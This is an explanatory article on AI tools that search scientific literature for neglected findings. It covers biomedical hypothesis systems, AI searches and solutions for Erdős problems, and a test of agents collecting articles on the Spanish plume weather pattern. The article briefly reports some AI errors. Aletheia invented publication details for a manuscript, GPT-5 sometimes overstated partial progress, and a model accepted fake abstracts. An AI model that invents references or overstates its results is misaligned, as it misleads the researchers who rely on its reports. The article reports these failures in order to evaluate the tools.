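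Researchers also had trouble telling whether their methods worked. According to Bekhuis, developers almost always evaluated a new system by having it repeat Swanson's earliest findings. Preiss and colleagues could collect only seven discoveries that earlier researchers had used for such tests. A developer can tune a system until it finds the expected answer, and the test can be far too easy to pass. Preiss and colleagues counted a discovery as reproduced if the system found at least one linking term. Before they merged synonyms and filtered the results, the terms linking Raynaud's and fish oil were "patient" and "volunteer helper", either of which would have been enough to pass.

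Few working scientists took up the tools. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, four practitioners writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), count roughly 25 specific hypotheses that a handful of groups, mostly the people who built the software, had published. They also point out that the candidates most likely to be true tend to be dull, a problem that better filtering would not solve. If one steroid helps patients with COVID-19, a similar steroid probably does too, and a specialist would think of that without a computer. Surprising candidates are more valuable but less likely to be right.

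### Testing a system against later discoveries

A time-sliced test avoids relying on the few famous cases. The tester gives the system only literature published before a cut-off date, then checks its predictions against what researchers published afterwards. Bekhuis recommended something similar in 2006. The test provides thousands or millions of answers to check against, so the tester can calculate precision and recall.

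Preiss and colleagues compared their candidates from 2000 to 2005 with relations that first appeared between 2006 and 2010. Of the 787 million candidates generated from titles, about 1.4 million appeared in later papers, a precision of 0.18%. Precision was about 0.005% for candidates generated from whole abstracts.

A system can also score much better or worse depending on which list of later discoveries the tester uses. Preiss and colleagues used three programs to extract new relations from the later papers. Together the programs found about 1.96 million relations, but only 4,106 of them (0.2%) were found by all three.

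Time-sliced tests have a more basic flaw when applied to neglected findings. A true and useful connection counts as a mistake if nobody has followed it up, while a prediction of what several laboratories were about to publish anyway counts as a success. A high score is evidence that a system can anticipate research, but it may be a poor guide to whether the system can find what researchers overlook.

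Language models add the problem of leakage. The cut-off date limits which papers the system can search, but the model may have learned the answer from later text during training. If someone gives a current model only papers from before 1986 and asks it for a treatment for Raynaud's, it might well appear to discover fish oil when it is recalling the answer from the many later documents about Swanson's work.

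One remedy is to use an older model whose training data ends before the cut-off, though older models are weaker. Another is to test a new model only on results published since its training data ended, which leaves fewer results and less time for other scientists to check them. Neither helps if the tester accidentally gives the system later papers, or summaries written with knowledge of them.

### What language models add

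A count of shared terms shows only that two words appear together. A language model can read the abstracts and classify them as supporting, contradicting or unrelated to the proposed link. This could remove much of the checking that made the older method impractical.

*SKiM-GPT* (Freeman, Millikin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works this way. It searches PubMed abstracts for a disease, a gene and a drug, and uses a statistical test to find terms that appear together more often than expected by chance. A small language model then discards irrelevant abstracts, and a large model uses the remaining ones to score a hypothesis such as "this drug treats this disease through its effect on this gene" from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported).

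Freeman and colleagues tested it on 14 hypotheses, running each ten times and comparing the median score with the median from four experts who read the same abstracts. The two medians had the same direction for 13 of the 14 hypotheses without the relevance filter, and for all 14 with it. Each expert spent an average of 8.4 hours on 159 abstracts, while the system took about 14 minutes and cost $8.62.

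The result is encouraging, but the sample is small and the experts were not independent, since all four are among the paper's authors and two of them chose the hypotheses. In another test, Freeman and colleagues took the 20 strongest statistical links between breast cancer, human genes and approved drugs. The system classified 19 correctly, including three false leads that it rejected. It failed on "SLN", a gene name that usually stands for "sentinel lymph node" in papers on cancer. The human judges used existing clinical and laboratory evidence to decide which links were true, so the test measured whether the system could recognise what was already known. Some of the true links were weak. Erlotinib and gefitinib, for example, help only some breast cancer patients.

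The statistical step also works poorly for neglected findings, because it favours links that many papers mention. Suppose an index holds a million abstracts, of which 1,000 mention a disease and 500 mention a gene. The number expected to mention both by chance is 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5. If ten abstracts mention both, the probability of at least that many by chance is less than one in a billion. If only one does, the probability is about 39%, so the link looks like a coincidence, even if that abstract belongs to a forgotten paper with the crucial result. A single paper stands out more if only five abstracts mention the gene, because the probability falls to about 0.5%, but the link still ranks far below one that ten papers mention.

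The system at least seems to use the papers it retrieves. Freeman and colleagues asked whether each of 20 approved breast cancer drugs improves patients' outcomes. Without any abstracts, the median score was +2, which must have come from the model's training. When they supplied fake abstracts reporting that the drugs had no effect or did harm, the model strongly supported whichever hypothesis matched the abstracts. This is a good sign for neglected findings, because a model that relied on its training over the text would tend to dismiss an obscure paper that contradicts the usual view. It is also a risk, because the model accepted false abstracts just as readily.

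*BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has language models write the hypotheses. The system, BioDisco, combines a literature search with a database of known relations between genes, drugs and diseases. One model proposes a hypothesis, another scores it, and others look for more evidence and revise it, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran two time-sliced tests.

The first used 134 findings from papers published in August 2023. The system could search only papers published up to December 2022, and its underlying model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had training data ending in September 2021, which is a sound defence against leakage. The researchers converted BioDisco's hypotheses and the published ones into embeddings and measured their cosine similarity. The median was 0.68, compared with 0.34 between published hypotheses on unrelated topics. But BioDisco had received the background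 to each finding, so its hypotheses were bound to be closer in subject than two unrelated papers. A fairer comparison would have used wrong hypotheses on the same topic, because opposite claims such as "this gene promotes inflammation" and "this gene suppresses inflammation" can easily have similar embeddings.

For the second test, the researchers gave BioDisco 300 pairs, such as a chemical and a gene, and checked whether its hypothesis for each pair implied the correct relation, positive or negative. The system could search papers up to December 2024, and the answers came from work published later. Accuracy was 90% for chemicals and genes, 83% for pairs of genes and 82% for diseases and genes, where guessing would get about half right. These scores are good, but the problem was much easier than Swanson's because the researchers had removed every pair without a relation. BioDisco never had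 to work out which of the billions of possible pairs were worth studying.

Nine medical researchers also rated some of BioDisco's hypotheses. They found the revised versions more novel than the first drafts, but not necessarily easier to verify. Nobody tested the hypotheses in a laboratory. One worked example raises doubts about how new they were. BioDisco generated the hypothesis that the protein GPR153 switches on inflammatory genes in the muscle cells of injured blood vessels, through a particular signalling pathway. The system's scoring step gave this 4 out of 5 for novelty. Yet its search had found a 2025 paper reporting that GPR153 promotes inflammatory genes in those cells, and its background summary already mentioned the pathway.

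GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, which BioDisco used for most of its other work, are now far behind the best models, so newer systems would probably score higher. Better models should help most with reading and judging papers, but they cannot read text that the search doesn't retrieve. SKiM-GPT, for example, searches only titles and abstracts for exact matches to the terms its user enters.

### From hypothesis to experiment

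Drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, is the most natural application of the ABC model. An existing drug already has a literature, so a program can look for diseases that share a B with it. Doctors were finding new uses for old drugs long before Swanson, so Smalheiser and colleagues give their own subject too much credit when they argue that the whole field owes its strategy to literature-based discovery. The two do use similar logic. For example, a common repurposing method looks for drugs that change the activity of genes in the opposite direction to a disease.

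In an early example described by Bekhuis, Marc Weeber and colleagues used a literature-based system to look for new uses for thalidomide, the sedative notorious for causing birth defects. They found published evidence that it might treat four other diseases, including chronic hepatitis C and acute pancreatitis. These were leads for clinicians to investigate, like most output from such systems. Smalheiser and colleagues report that experiments have confirmed some of the roughly 25 published hypotheses, but these programs have produced many more suggestions than anyone has tested.

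*Robin* (2025) describes a system of the same name, from the research organisation FutureHouse, whose ideas were tested in the laboratory. Its developers used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. A layer of cells at the back of the eye normally clears away debris by engulfing it. Robin proposed boosting this process with ROCK inhibitors, drugs that block an enzyme involved in cell shape and movement. Researchers tested candidate drugs on cells and fed the results back to Robin, which analysed them and suggested what to try next. Of the drugs tested, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, increased the engulfing most.

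Robin's proposal fits the ABC model. The disease is C, the engulfing of debris is B, and ROCK inhibitors are A. The proposal connected published findings, but there is little sign that it relied on forgotten ones. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, a related disease in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the eye. The *Robin* paper describes its proposal as the first to use them against the dry form by improving the clearance of debris, but that claim could be wrong if the search behind it missed earlier work.

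The experiments show that ripasudil makes cells in a dish engulf more material, but only a clinical trial could establish whether the drug preserves sight. Robin also needed specialists to write its instructions carefully, or its data analysis was unreliable.

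## Have AI assistants found forgotten results in mathematics?

The clearest cases of AI research assistants recovering forgotten work come from mathematics, and most concern problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He published more than 1,500 papers with hundreds of unsolved problems scattered through them, and the solutions ended up almost as scattered. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a website because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

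Bloom marks each problem "open" or "solved", but a problem marked "open" may already have been solved. He explains in a disclaimer on the site that the label reflects his current belief. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies led by OpenAI researchers, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) take "open" to mean roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems were marked "open".

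Mathematicians lose time on problems that someone has already solved. Mehtaab Sawhney, who worked on the Erdős case study, thought about problem #490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students. He eventually found that a 1976 paper contained a solution. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", does not identify the problem.

### The October 2025 announcement

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney came across problem #339, which looked too easy to still be open. In the past he would have tried one Google search after another, but this time he gave the problem to ChatGPT, which found a published solution, as he told Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. He then joined Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, to do the same for every problem that Bloom listed as open.

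For each problem, GPT-5 received a link to the problem's page, or a screenshot of it, and was given the same instructions to search the internet for a solution or partial progress even though the site called the problem open. Software ran many of these queries in parallel and used GPT-5 again to filter the replies. The search found published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on eleven more, although the November paper lists only ten partial results.

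Sellke's announcement described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, recounts what followed. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. Weil's post came down, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. Bloom also wrote that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without the exaggeration.

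GPT-5 found ten published solutions that mathematicians had missed, which is better evidence that AI can recover neglected findings than ten new proofs would have been. Sellke works for OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, but anyone can read the papers it found, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the company. Sawhney and Sellke report that the references were generally accurate and that they saw no case where GPT-5 falsely reported finding a solution, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

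The ten solutions cover roughly 1.5% of the problems then listed as open. The share of forgotten solutions that the search found is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the remaining problems also have one.

### How the model found three of them

Problem #339 is about additive bases. A set of whole numbers is an additive basis of order r if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most r members of the set. The square numbers are a basis of order 4, for example, because every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members of a basis of order r always make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers.

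The question appears in a 100-page paper from 1980 that lists many other problems and has about 700 citations. A citation index would list the citing papers without showing which one answers this question, and checking them by hand would take a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, given only a screenshot. The problem's number did not help, because Bloom's numbering is far more recent than the solution.

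The solution to Problem #515 was harder to find because it uses different vocabulary. The problem concerns entire functions, which are functions of a complex number z that are smooth everywhere, such as eᶻ. Erdős asked whether every entire function f that is not a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of |f(z)|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. Informally, the path has to go through regions where f grows quickly.

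A 1984 paper answers the question, but mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. It deals with integrals of e^(−F), where F is any subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. (Bubeck and colleagues give this definition the wrong way round.) The connection takes one line of algebra:

if F = λ log|f|, then e^(−F) = |f|^(−λ)

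The logarithm of |f| is subharmonic whenever f is entire, so the 1984 result covers Erdős's question. The logarithm is minus infinity wherever f is zero, which some definitions of "subharmonic" don't allow, but GPT-5 pointed to the passages showing that the paper's definition does. It later found a 256-page survey that had already mentioned the connection on page 27.

Keyword search would probably have failed here, because the distinctive part of the problem is a formula and the paper uses a more general one. An embedding search might have done better, since both texts are about integrals and growth in complex analysis, but it would only have listed the paper as a candidate. Someone would still have had to notice that a theorem about F implies a statement about f, and noticing this was the most useful thing GPT-5 did.

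Problem #1043 concerns the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. The question is whether there is always some straight line on which the region's projection, or shadow, has length at most 2. For the polynomial f(z) = z, the region is a disc of radius 1 and every shadow has length exactly 2.

The answer is no. In 1961 Christian Pommerenke noted that some region of this kind has a shadow longer than 2.386 in every direction. He put this in a brief comment between two theorems, in a paper that solved several problems from the same 1958 list. Many readers overlooked it, as did the reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematics reviews. Most of the proof is in a paper he published in German in 1959. GPT-5 found the comment, then translated and explained the German proof so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it. A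 search limited to titles, abstracts or reviews would have missed the comment, even if the index included Pommerenke's paper.

GPT-5 also supplied a missing step for problem #750, one of the partial results. The problem asks about a type of infinite network in which any m points would include nearly m/2 with no links between them. A 1982 paper proves a slightly different result, that (1 − ε)m of the points can be split into two groups with no links within either group. The larger group must contain at least half of those points, or (1/2 − ε/2)m, which is enough for the problem. The step is easy, but GPT-5 added it without being asked, so the search could succeed even if no document contained it.

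### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team worked on many of the same problems, but had its system try to solve them rather than look up the answers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes the results. The team's agent, Aletheia, writes a solution, and a second component checks the reasoning. The team ran it on all 700 problems then marked open and had mathematicians grade the solutions that passed the check.

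| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that its checker considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Answers that were correct for the problem Erdős intended | 13 |

The other 12 of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, sometimes because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on an interpretation Erdős could not have meant, which often made the problem trivial.

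The 13 good answers divide as follows in the current version of the study:

- **New (4):** Aletheia fully solved two problems and settled part of two more.
- **Identified in the literature (5):** Aletheia found that a published or circulated solution already existed.
- **Independent rediscovery (4):** Aletheia derived a solution, and people later found an earlier one.

So nine of the 13 already had an answer somewhere. The number of new solutions fell as the team kept looking. At one point the team counted nine new solutions, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, still gives an earlier count of five new and eight old. Every reduction came from finding earlier work, not from finding a mistake in the mathematics.

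Feng and colleagues had expected correctness to be the difficult part, but the longest and most difficult step was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question. This is a serious problem for using AI at scale, because the agent can produce 200 answers in a week and people must then search the literature for earlier versions of each good one.

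Problem #1089 is an example of how obscure that history can be. The problem is to find the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n different distances between them. On a plane, three points can all be the same distance apart, but four cannot, so the answer for two distances is 4. In d dimensions it is d + 2. Erdős wanted to know whether, for any fixed n, the number divided by d^(n−1) approaches a limit as d grows. The limit exists and equals 1/(n−1)!.

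Two mathematicians had answered this question in an offhand remark in 1981, apparently without realising that Erdős had posed it. Aletheia's logs show that it never opened their paper, although it repeatedly mentioned its sequel. Feng and colleagues therefore classify the answer as a rediscovery, but they suspect it came from training data, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Other answers were in even less likely places. Problem #397 was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team, and a forum user had dismissed that question as too easy. Most of the solution to #659 was in a 2014 blog post. A doctoral thesis settled #705. The solution to one part of #1105 was in an unpublished manuscript that Bloom's page already mentioned, and Aletheia invented publication details for the manuscript.

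Aletheia found only five of the nine earlier solutions. In the other four cases, it solved the problem again, and people found the earlier solution. Without their checks, the study would have reported those four results as new, and the earlier papers would have stayed forgotten.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They suspect that people worked out even the four new answers years ago and thought them too minor to publish. Scientific American points out that a solution to one of the more obscure Erdős problems is rarely worth submitting to a journal and that later papers rarely cite it. Most of these recoveries are therefore minor. They saved people from working on solved problems, but there is little sign that they changed a field.

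### What a failed search is worth

After the October episode, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting failed searches on the website, in which GPT-5 and other models had found no solution to a particular problem. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that a published solution is unlikely to exist. Others can see from these reports which problems have already been searched, and posting them does a little to counter the habit, criticised by Tao (2026), of publicising AI successes and keeping quiet about failures.

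How much a failed search should change anyone's mind depends on its recall. Let p be the chance, before searching, that a published solution exists, and r the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a solution exists is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a solution to a problem has already been published. If a search would find an existing solution 80% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%, so the failed search is weak evidence that no solution exists. These numbers are invented, but a search is surely less likely to find a remark between two theorems than a paper with the problem in its title. Repeating the search with a similar model may not help much, because it could easily miss the paper for the same reason.

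So far, r appears to be well below 100%. Seven of the nine old solutions in the DeepMind study are to problems numbered below 1,000, which were probably already on the site when Sawhney and Sellke searched in October. If so, their search missed all seven.

One of the seven was #333. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated solution to the problem. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely by itself before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, Quanta Magazine reports. The DeepMind team already knew this because Aletheia had cited that paper in the last line of its answer.

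Failed web searches can't rule out an earlier solution, because some solutions aren't online. When an AI system solved problem #281 in January 2026, people at first believed the solution was new. They then learned that a little-known theorem by a mathematician named Rogers reduces the problem to a result that Erdős and Harold Davenport had proved in 1936. Rogers' theorem appeared in a 1966 textbook and was not available online, according to *Rogers theorem on sieving*. The AI's proof was different, so it still added something.

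Even authors can forget what they have made public. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians gave AI systems ten problems whose solutions the group had not published. They had first tested the problems on language models to check that no answers were already available. Someone soon found a partial proof for the problem Martin Hairer had set, on an archived copy of his personal website.

These failures matter more now that models solve Erdős problems outright. The first clear case was #728, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026. Tao described it as solved more or less autonomously, and noted that in most earlier cases people had later found a solution in the literature. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, one of his best-known problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that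 GPT-6 Astra has since solved 5 of 68 problems that Bloom chose as significant and difficult. *Erdős problems in the AI era* records that 576 of the database's 1,221 problems had been resolved by 17 October 2026.

Literature search still accounts for much of the progress. *From Solvers to Research* counts the entries through June 2026 in a public register that Tao started. The register lists AI literature searches for 77 problems and solutions by AI alone for 57. For another 24, an AI system produced a solution and people then found comparable work in the literature.

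### Why mathematics, and what about other sciences?

Mathematics suits this kind of search because its questions are unusually exact. A model can test whether a theorem implies the statement it is looking for, even when the two share no words, and a reader can then check the answer without running an experiment. A result's age also matters little, since Pommerenke's argument from 1961 is still valid.

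Finding a forgotten paper settles much less in most other sciences than in mathematics. For example, a perfect search would have returned the 1982 report of Ebola antibodies in Liberia, but only testing more blood could have resolved the researchers' doubts about their antibody test.

Bloom's list was at least as important as the model. It provided several hundred specific questions to search for, and Bloom had already worked out what Erdős probably meant where the wording was unclear. Most neglected findings don't answer a question that someone has already listed. In the Liberian case, someone would first have had to think of asking whether Ebola was already in the country.

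Some evidence suggests that a list isn't essential. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, and his colleagues had proved a theorem about covering a set with a small number of reference points, so that every point in the set is at most a fixed multiple of some reference point in every coordinate. He gave GPT-5 the theorem and asked for similar known results. Its answers included a paper from 2000 on multi-objective optimisation, the study of trade-offs between goals such as cost and speed. The paper looked so unrelated that a reader could have thought GPT-5 had made it up. But its proof contained much the same idea, and the connection led the group to extend its theorem.

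That search crossed from one field to another, as Swanson wanted literature-based discovery to do. But the 2000 paper was already a classic in its own field, so it was much easier to find than a remark nobody had noticed. Zhivotovskiy also started with an exact theorem, which a doctor with a puzzling patient does not have.

Parts of other sciences may come close to these conditions. A chemist can ask whether anyone has made a particular compound, and the answer is fairly easy to recognise. Whether a diet helps with a disease is a harder question, because papers differ in their doses, patients and measures of success, and a model has to judge whether a study is close enough to count. Misreadings would probably be more common with such questions than in mathematics, and even in mathematics Aletheia answered the wrong question in 50 of its 63 technically correct solutions.

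## How much of a known literature do AI search tools find?

The Erdős searches found solutions that mathematicians had missed, but nobody knows how many others the searches failed to find. Counting them requires a subject whose literature someone has already collected.

One such subject is the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that can bring severe thunderstorms to western Europe. In the original definition, the plume is a stream of warm, dry air above a moist layer. The meteorologist David Schultz and two colleagues searched by hand for articles containing the exact phrase "Spanish plume", using Google Scholar, the subscription database Web of Science, and the journals of the American Meteorological Society and Britain's Royal Meteorological Society. Their 2025 review lists 102 peer-reviewed articles published from 1968 to 2023, of which 84 mention the plume only in passing and 18 discuss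 it in substance. The reviewers called four of the 18 essential, including the 1968 article that first described the mechanism.

### Five tools and 102 articles

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find the same literature in July and August 2026. Three were deep research agents, which people use through a chat page. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, were coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can operate its browser. The researchers gave all five the same prompt, in which they asked for as many articles containing the phrase as possible, named the four sources the reviewers had used, and required evidence that the phrase appeared in each article. None of the tools received the review or its list.

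| Tool | Model | Articles found (of 102) | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude, chat page | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

Before any login, the five tools together found 57 articles. The true total may be slightly higher, because Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16. The tools missed substantial articles as well as passing mentions, and each found only 4 to 12 of the 18 substantial ones. Every article they named exists, although two reports gave wrong titles for real articles.

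The tools did much better on recent work. At least one of them found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward, compared with 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

The tools had the exact phrase to search for, so they did not have to deal with the unfamiliar vocabulary that hides so much forgotten work. But a search of titles and abstracts would miss an article that uses the phrase only once, deep in the text. The results are therefore a good measure of how well the tools reach the full text of articles, but not of how well they recognise a relevant idea in unfamiliar words.

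The test covered a single topic, and each tool ran only once, so some of the differences between tools may be due to chance. Al Kalbani and colleagues used each company's entry-level paid plan, which limits how much a deep research agent can search. A more expensive plan or a newer model might well find more.

### What a library login changed

Al Kalbani and colleagues then ran both coding agents with the same prompt, first without library access and then with it. They cleared the browser's cookies for the first run, and one of them signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions for the second. With access, Codex's total rose from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform, where Codex went from 21 of 62 articles to 53 and Claude Code from 12 to 53.

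The login also changed which periods the agents covered:

| Agent | Share found, published before 2000 | Share found, published from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, no login | 28% | 59% |
| Codex, with login | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Code, no login | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Code, with login | 39% | 93% |

With the login, Codex found old articles almost as often as new ones. It found three of the four articles from before 1995, compared with none without it. Claude Code had the same subscriptions but still missed most of the older work.

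Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that access limited the tools more than capability did. That seems right for the total number of articles found, since the same agent with the same prompt found two to five times as many after the login. The conclusion is less clearly right for old articles, where Claude Code remained far behind Codex even with the same access.

These figures also affect how much to infer from a failed search. Given Codex's recall for articles from before 2000, finding nothing would lower a 10% chance that an article exists to about 7% without a login and about 3% with one. When a chat assistant answers that nobody has studied something, a researcher has usually learned little about the older literature.

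### What got in the way

The search logs reveal four barriers.

**Subscriptions.** Neither coding agent could use Web of Science without the university's subscription, and many of the articles themselves were behind paywalls.

Web of Science covers only titles, abstracts and keywords. It returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which covers full text, returned 183. Paying for a database that lacks full text therefore does not help if the finding is only in the body of an article.

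Google Scholar interrupted both coding agents, in Codex's case with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code completely but let Codex in. The society makes its articles free to read a year after publication, yet before logging in, Claude Code found none of its 11 articles on the list, while Codex found 8. An agent can therefore be blocked from an article that anyone can read for free. Logging in also got the agents past some of these blocks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the subscriptions from the effect of looking like a legitimate visitor.

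The magazine *Weather* published 35 of the 102 articles. For issues from before about 2005, Wiley's website has the body of each article only as a scanned image, so no search can match a phrase inside it. The tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from that period, compared with 7 of 11 from other journals. They missed a 1998 study of storms over the United Kingdom, one of the four essential articles.

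The user sees none of this in the answer. The list may be short because a website blocked the tool or because few papers exist, and the user can tell which only from the agent's log. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore recommend reading the log to see where the tool got stuck, and searching separately for older articles.

### The missing middle

In *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (Chronicle of Higher Education, 2026), Mya Poe and Dylan Dryer argue that literature reviews written with AI have a "missing middle". Such reviews cite a handful of foundational works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster from 2023 onward, but little in between. Poe and Dryer blame publishers' paywalls. If they are right, AI tools would cause a generation of ordinary research to be neglected.

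The Spanish plume results fit part of this. The tools found a much smaller share of articles from 1995 to 2019 than of later ones, and for Codex a library login nearly eliminated the difference, as expected if paywalls are the cause. But a missing middle would also require the tools to cover earlier articles well, and the list has only four from before 1995. The tools found two of these (50%), about the same share as for the middle period (48%). These results fit equally well with the tools missing older articles in general.

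Which two articles the tools named is more informative than the percentage. They named the 1968 article that described the mechanism and the 1986 article that made the name popular. Both are on the reviewers' list of four essential works, and the two articles that no tool named are not. Poe and Dryer would expect this, because later articles often mention founding works, while a tool has to find an ordinary article from 1990 directly. However, two articles are very weak evidence.

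Paywalls may not be the only cause either. In another part of the study, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, and had each write a synthesis of the literature. NotebookLM cited the oldest and newest articles more often than those in between. Claude Code cited a larger share of newer articles than of older ones, while Codex tended to cite older ones. With only one synthesis from each tool, these patterns could be due to chance, but they suggest that a tool can leave out a period even when it has every article.

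Tools also did not always use the right article when they had it. One tool had the 1968 article, which defines the plume as dry air above a moist layer, but its synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several later articles make the same mistake.

The tools were also poor at telling substantial articles from passing mentions. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but Codex and NotebookLM also labelled more than three-quarters of the passing mentions as substantial, and Claude Code mislabelled 40% of them. Someone using these labels to find the few important articles would still have to read most of the articles.

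### Publishers that withhold abstracts

Search tools can often use only the abstract of a closed article, and some publishers have been withdrawing abstracts from open indexes. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, AI search tools commonly use the open index OpenAlex. OpenAlex collects abstracts from several places, including Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit basic information about their articles, but many publishers leave the abstracts out. Nees Jan van Eck and Ludo Waltman found that Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, IEEE and the American Chemical Society deposited none in 2023 and 2024 (cited in *OpenAlex*, 2025, a review of the index).

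OpenAlex used to fill much of this gap by copying abstracts from publishers' web pages and from an older Microsoft index. In November 2022 it had to remove the abstracts of Springer Nature articles that are not open access. A user noticed that abstracts from *Nature* were missing, and in the thread *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?* (Augustyn, 2023) Casey Meyer of OpenAlex blamed copyright and licensing problems.

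Two years later, OpenAlex also removed Elsevier abstracts. Kramer (2024), in *More open abstracts?*, estimated that the index would lose up to 11.5 million abstracts of closed articles from all years. Before the removal, OpenAlex had abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's recent journal articles. By September 2025 the figure was 22.5%, according to a summary by Library Learning Space (2025) of an article by the librarian Aaron Tay.

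The problem extends beyond OpenAlex. In the discussion thread *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (Kramer, 2024), Tay reported that Elicit and Undermind, a similar tool, had trouble with Elsevier and Springer abstracts. Both tools draw on Semantic Scholar, another large open index.

The publishers have a commercial reason for this, since abstracts became more valuable once AI companies wanted text to train on and search. Kramer points out that Elsevier had announced its own AI tool, which relies heavily on abstracts, and had sold another developer the right to use its journals' abstracts. A researcher may therefore find a paper with one company's assistant and miss it with another's because of a licensing deal.

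A search can miss a paper entirely if the paper has no abstract. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a system that compares scientific papers with patents using embeddings. The system left out the 45.5% of works in OpenAlex that had no English abstract in May 2024, because they had too little text to embed. Publishers are responsible for only some of these gaps, since many of the works have an abstract in another language and OpenAlex also counts items such as tables of contents and advertisements as works.

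Far fewer abstracts may be missing in biomedicine. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) checked 4,000 biomedical papers, 360 of them from Elsevier. Crossref had no abstract for any of the 360, but OpenAlex was missing only 23 abstracts in the whole sample, so it must have had at least 337 of Elsevier's. That is far more than a coverage of 22.5% would predict. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex also takes abstracts from PubMed, which had 99% of the sample. If so, the missing abstracts are mainly in fields that have no equivalent of PubMed. An old, closed-access article in engineering or geology that few people cite would then be among the hardest for an assistant to find, since the tool may have only its title.

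### Tests where access was not the problem

Tools also miss many relevant papers whose titles and abstracts they can search. In *ScholarQuest*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a collection of over a million papers and gave the systems they tested access to every title and abstract. They wrote 1,111 computer science questions and compiled the answers by searching several indexes, following citations and having language models judge each candidate. The best dedicated search agent found 35% of the relevant papers, and Google Scholar found 10%.

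General-purpose models can do better. GPT-5.6 Sol found 65% of the relevant papers on a subset of 100 questions whose wording and answers researchers had checked and revised by hand. The same model runs Codex, which found 41% of the Spanish plume articles without a login. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the results are at least consistent with limited access having held Codex back. GPT-5.6 Sol found 82% of the papers when the question named a particular task or dataset, but only 41% when the question set limits on what to include. On one such question, about remote but not local replication, all three dedicated agents treated the excluded topic as a search term and found none of the eight relevant papers.

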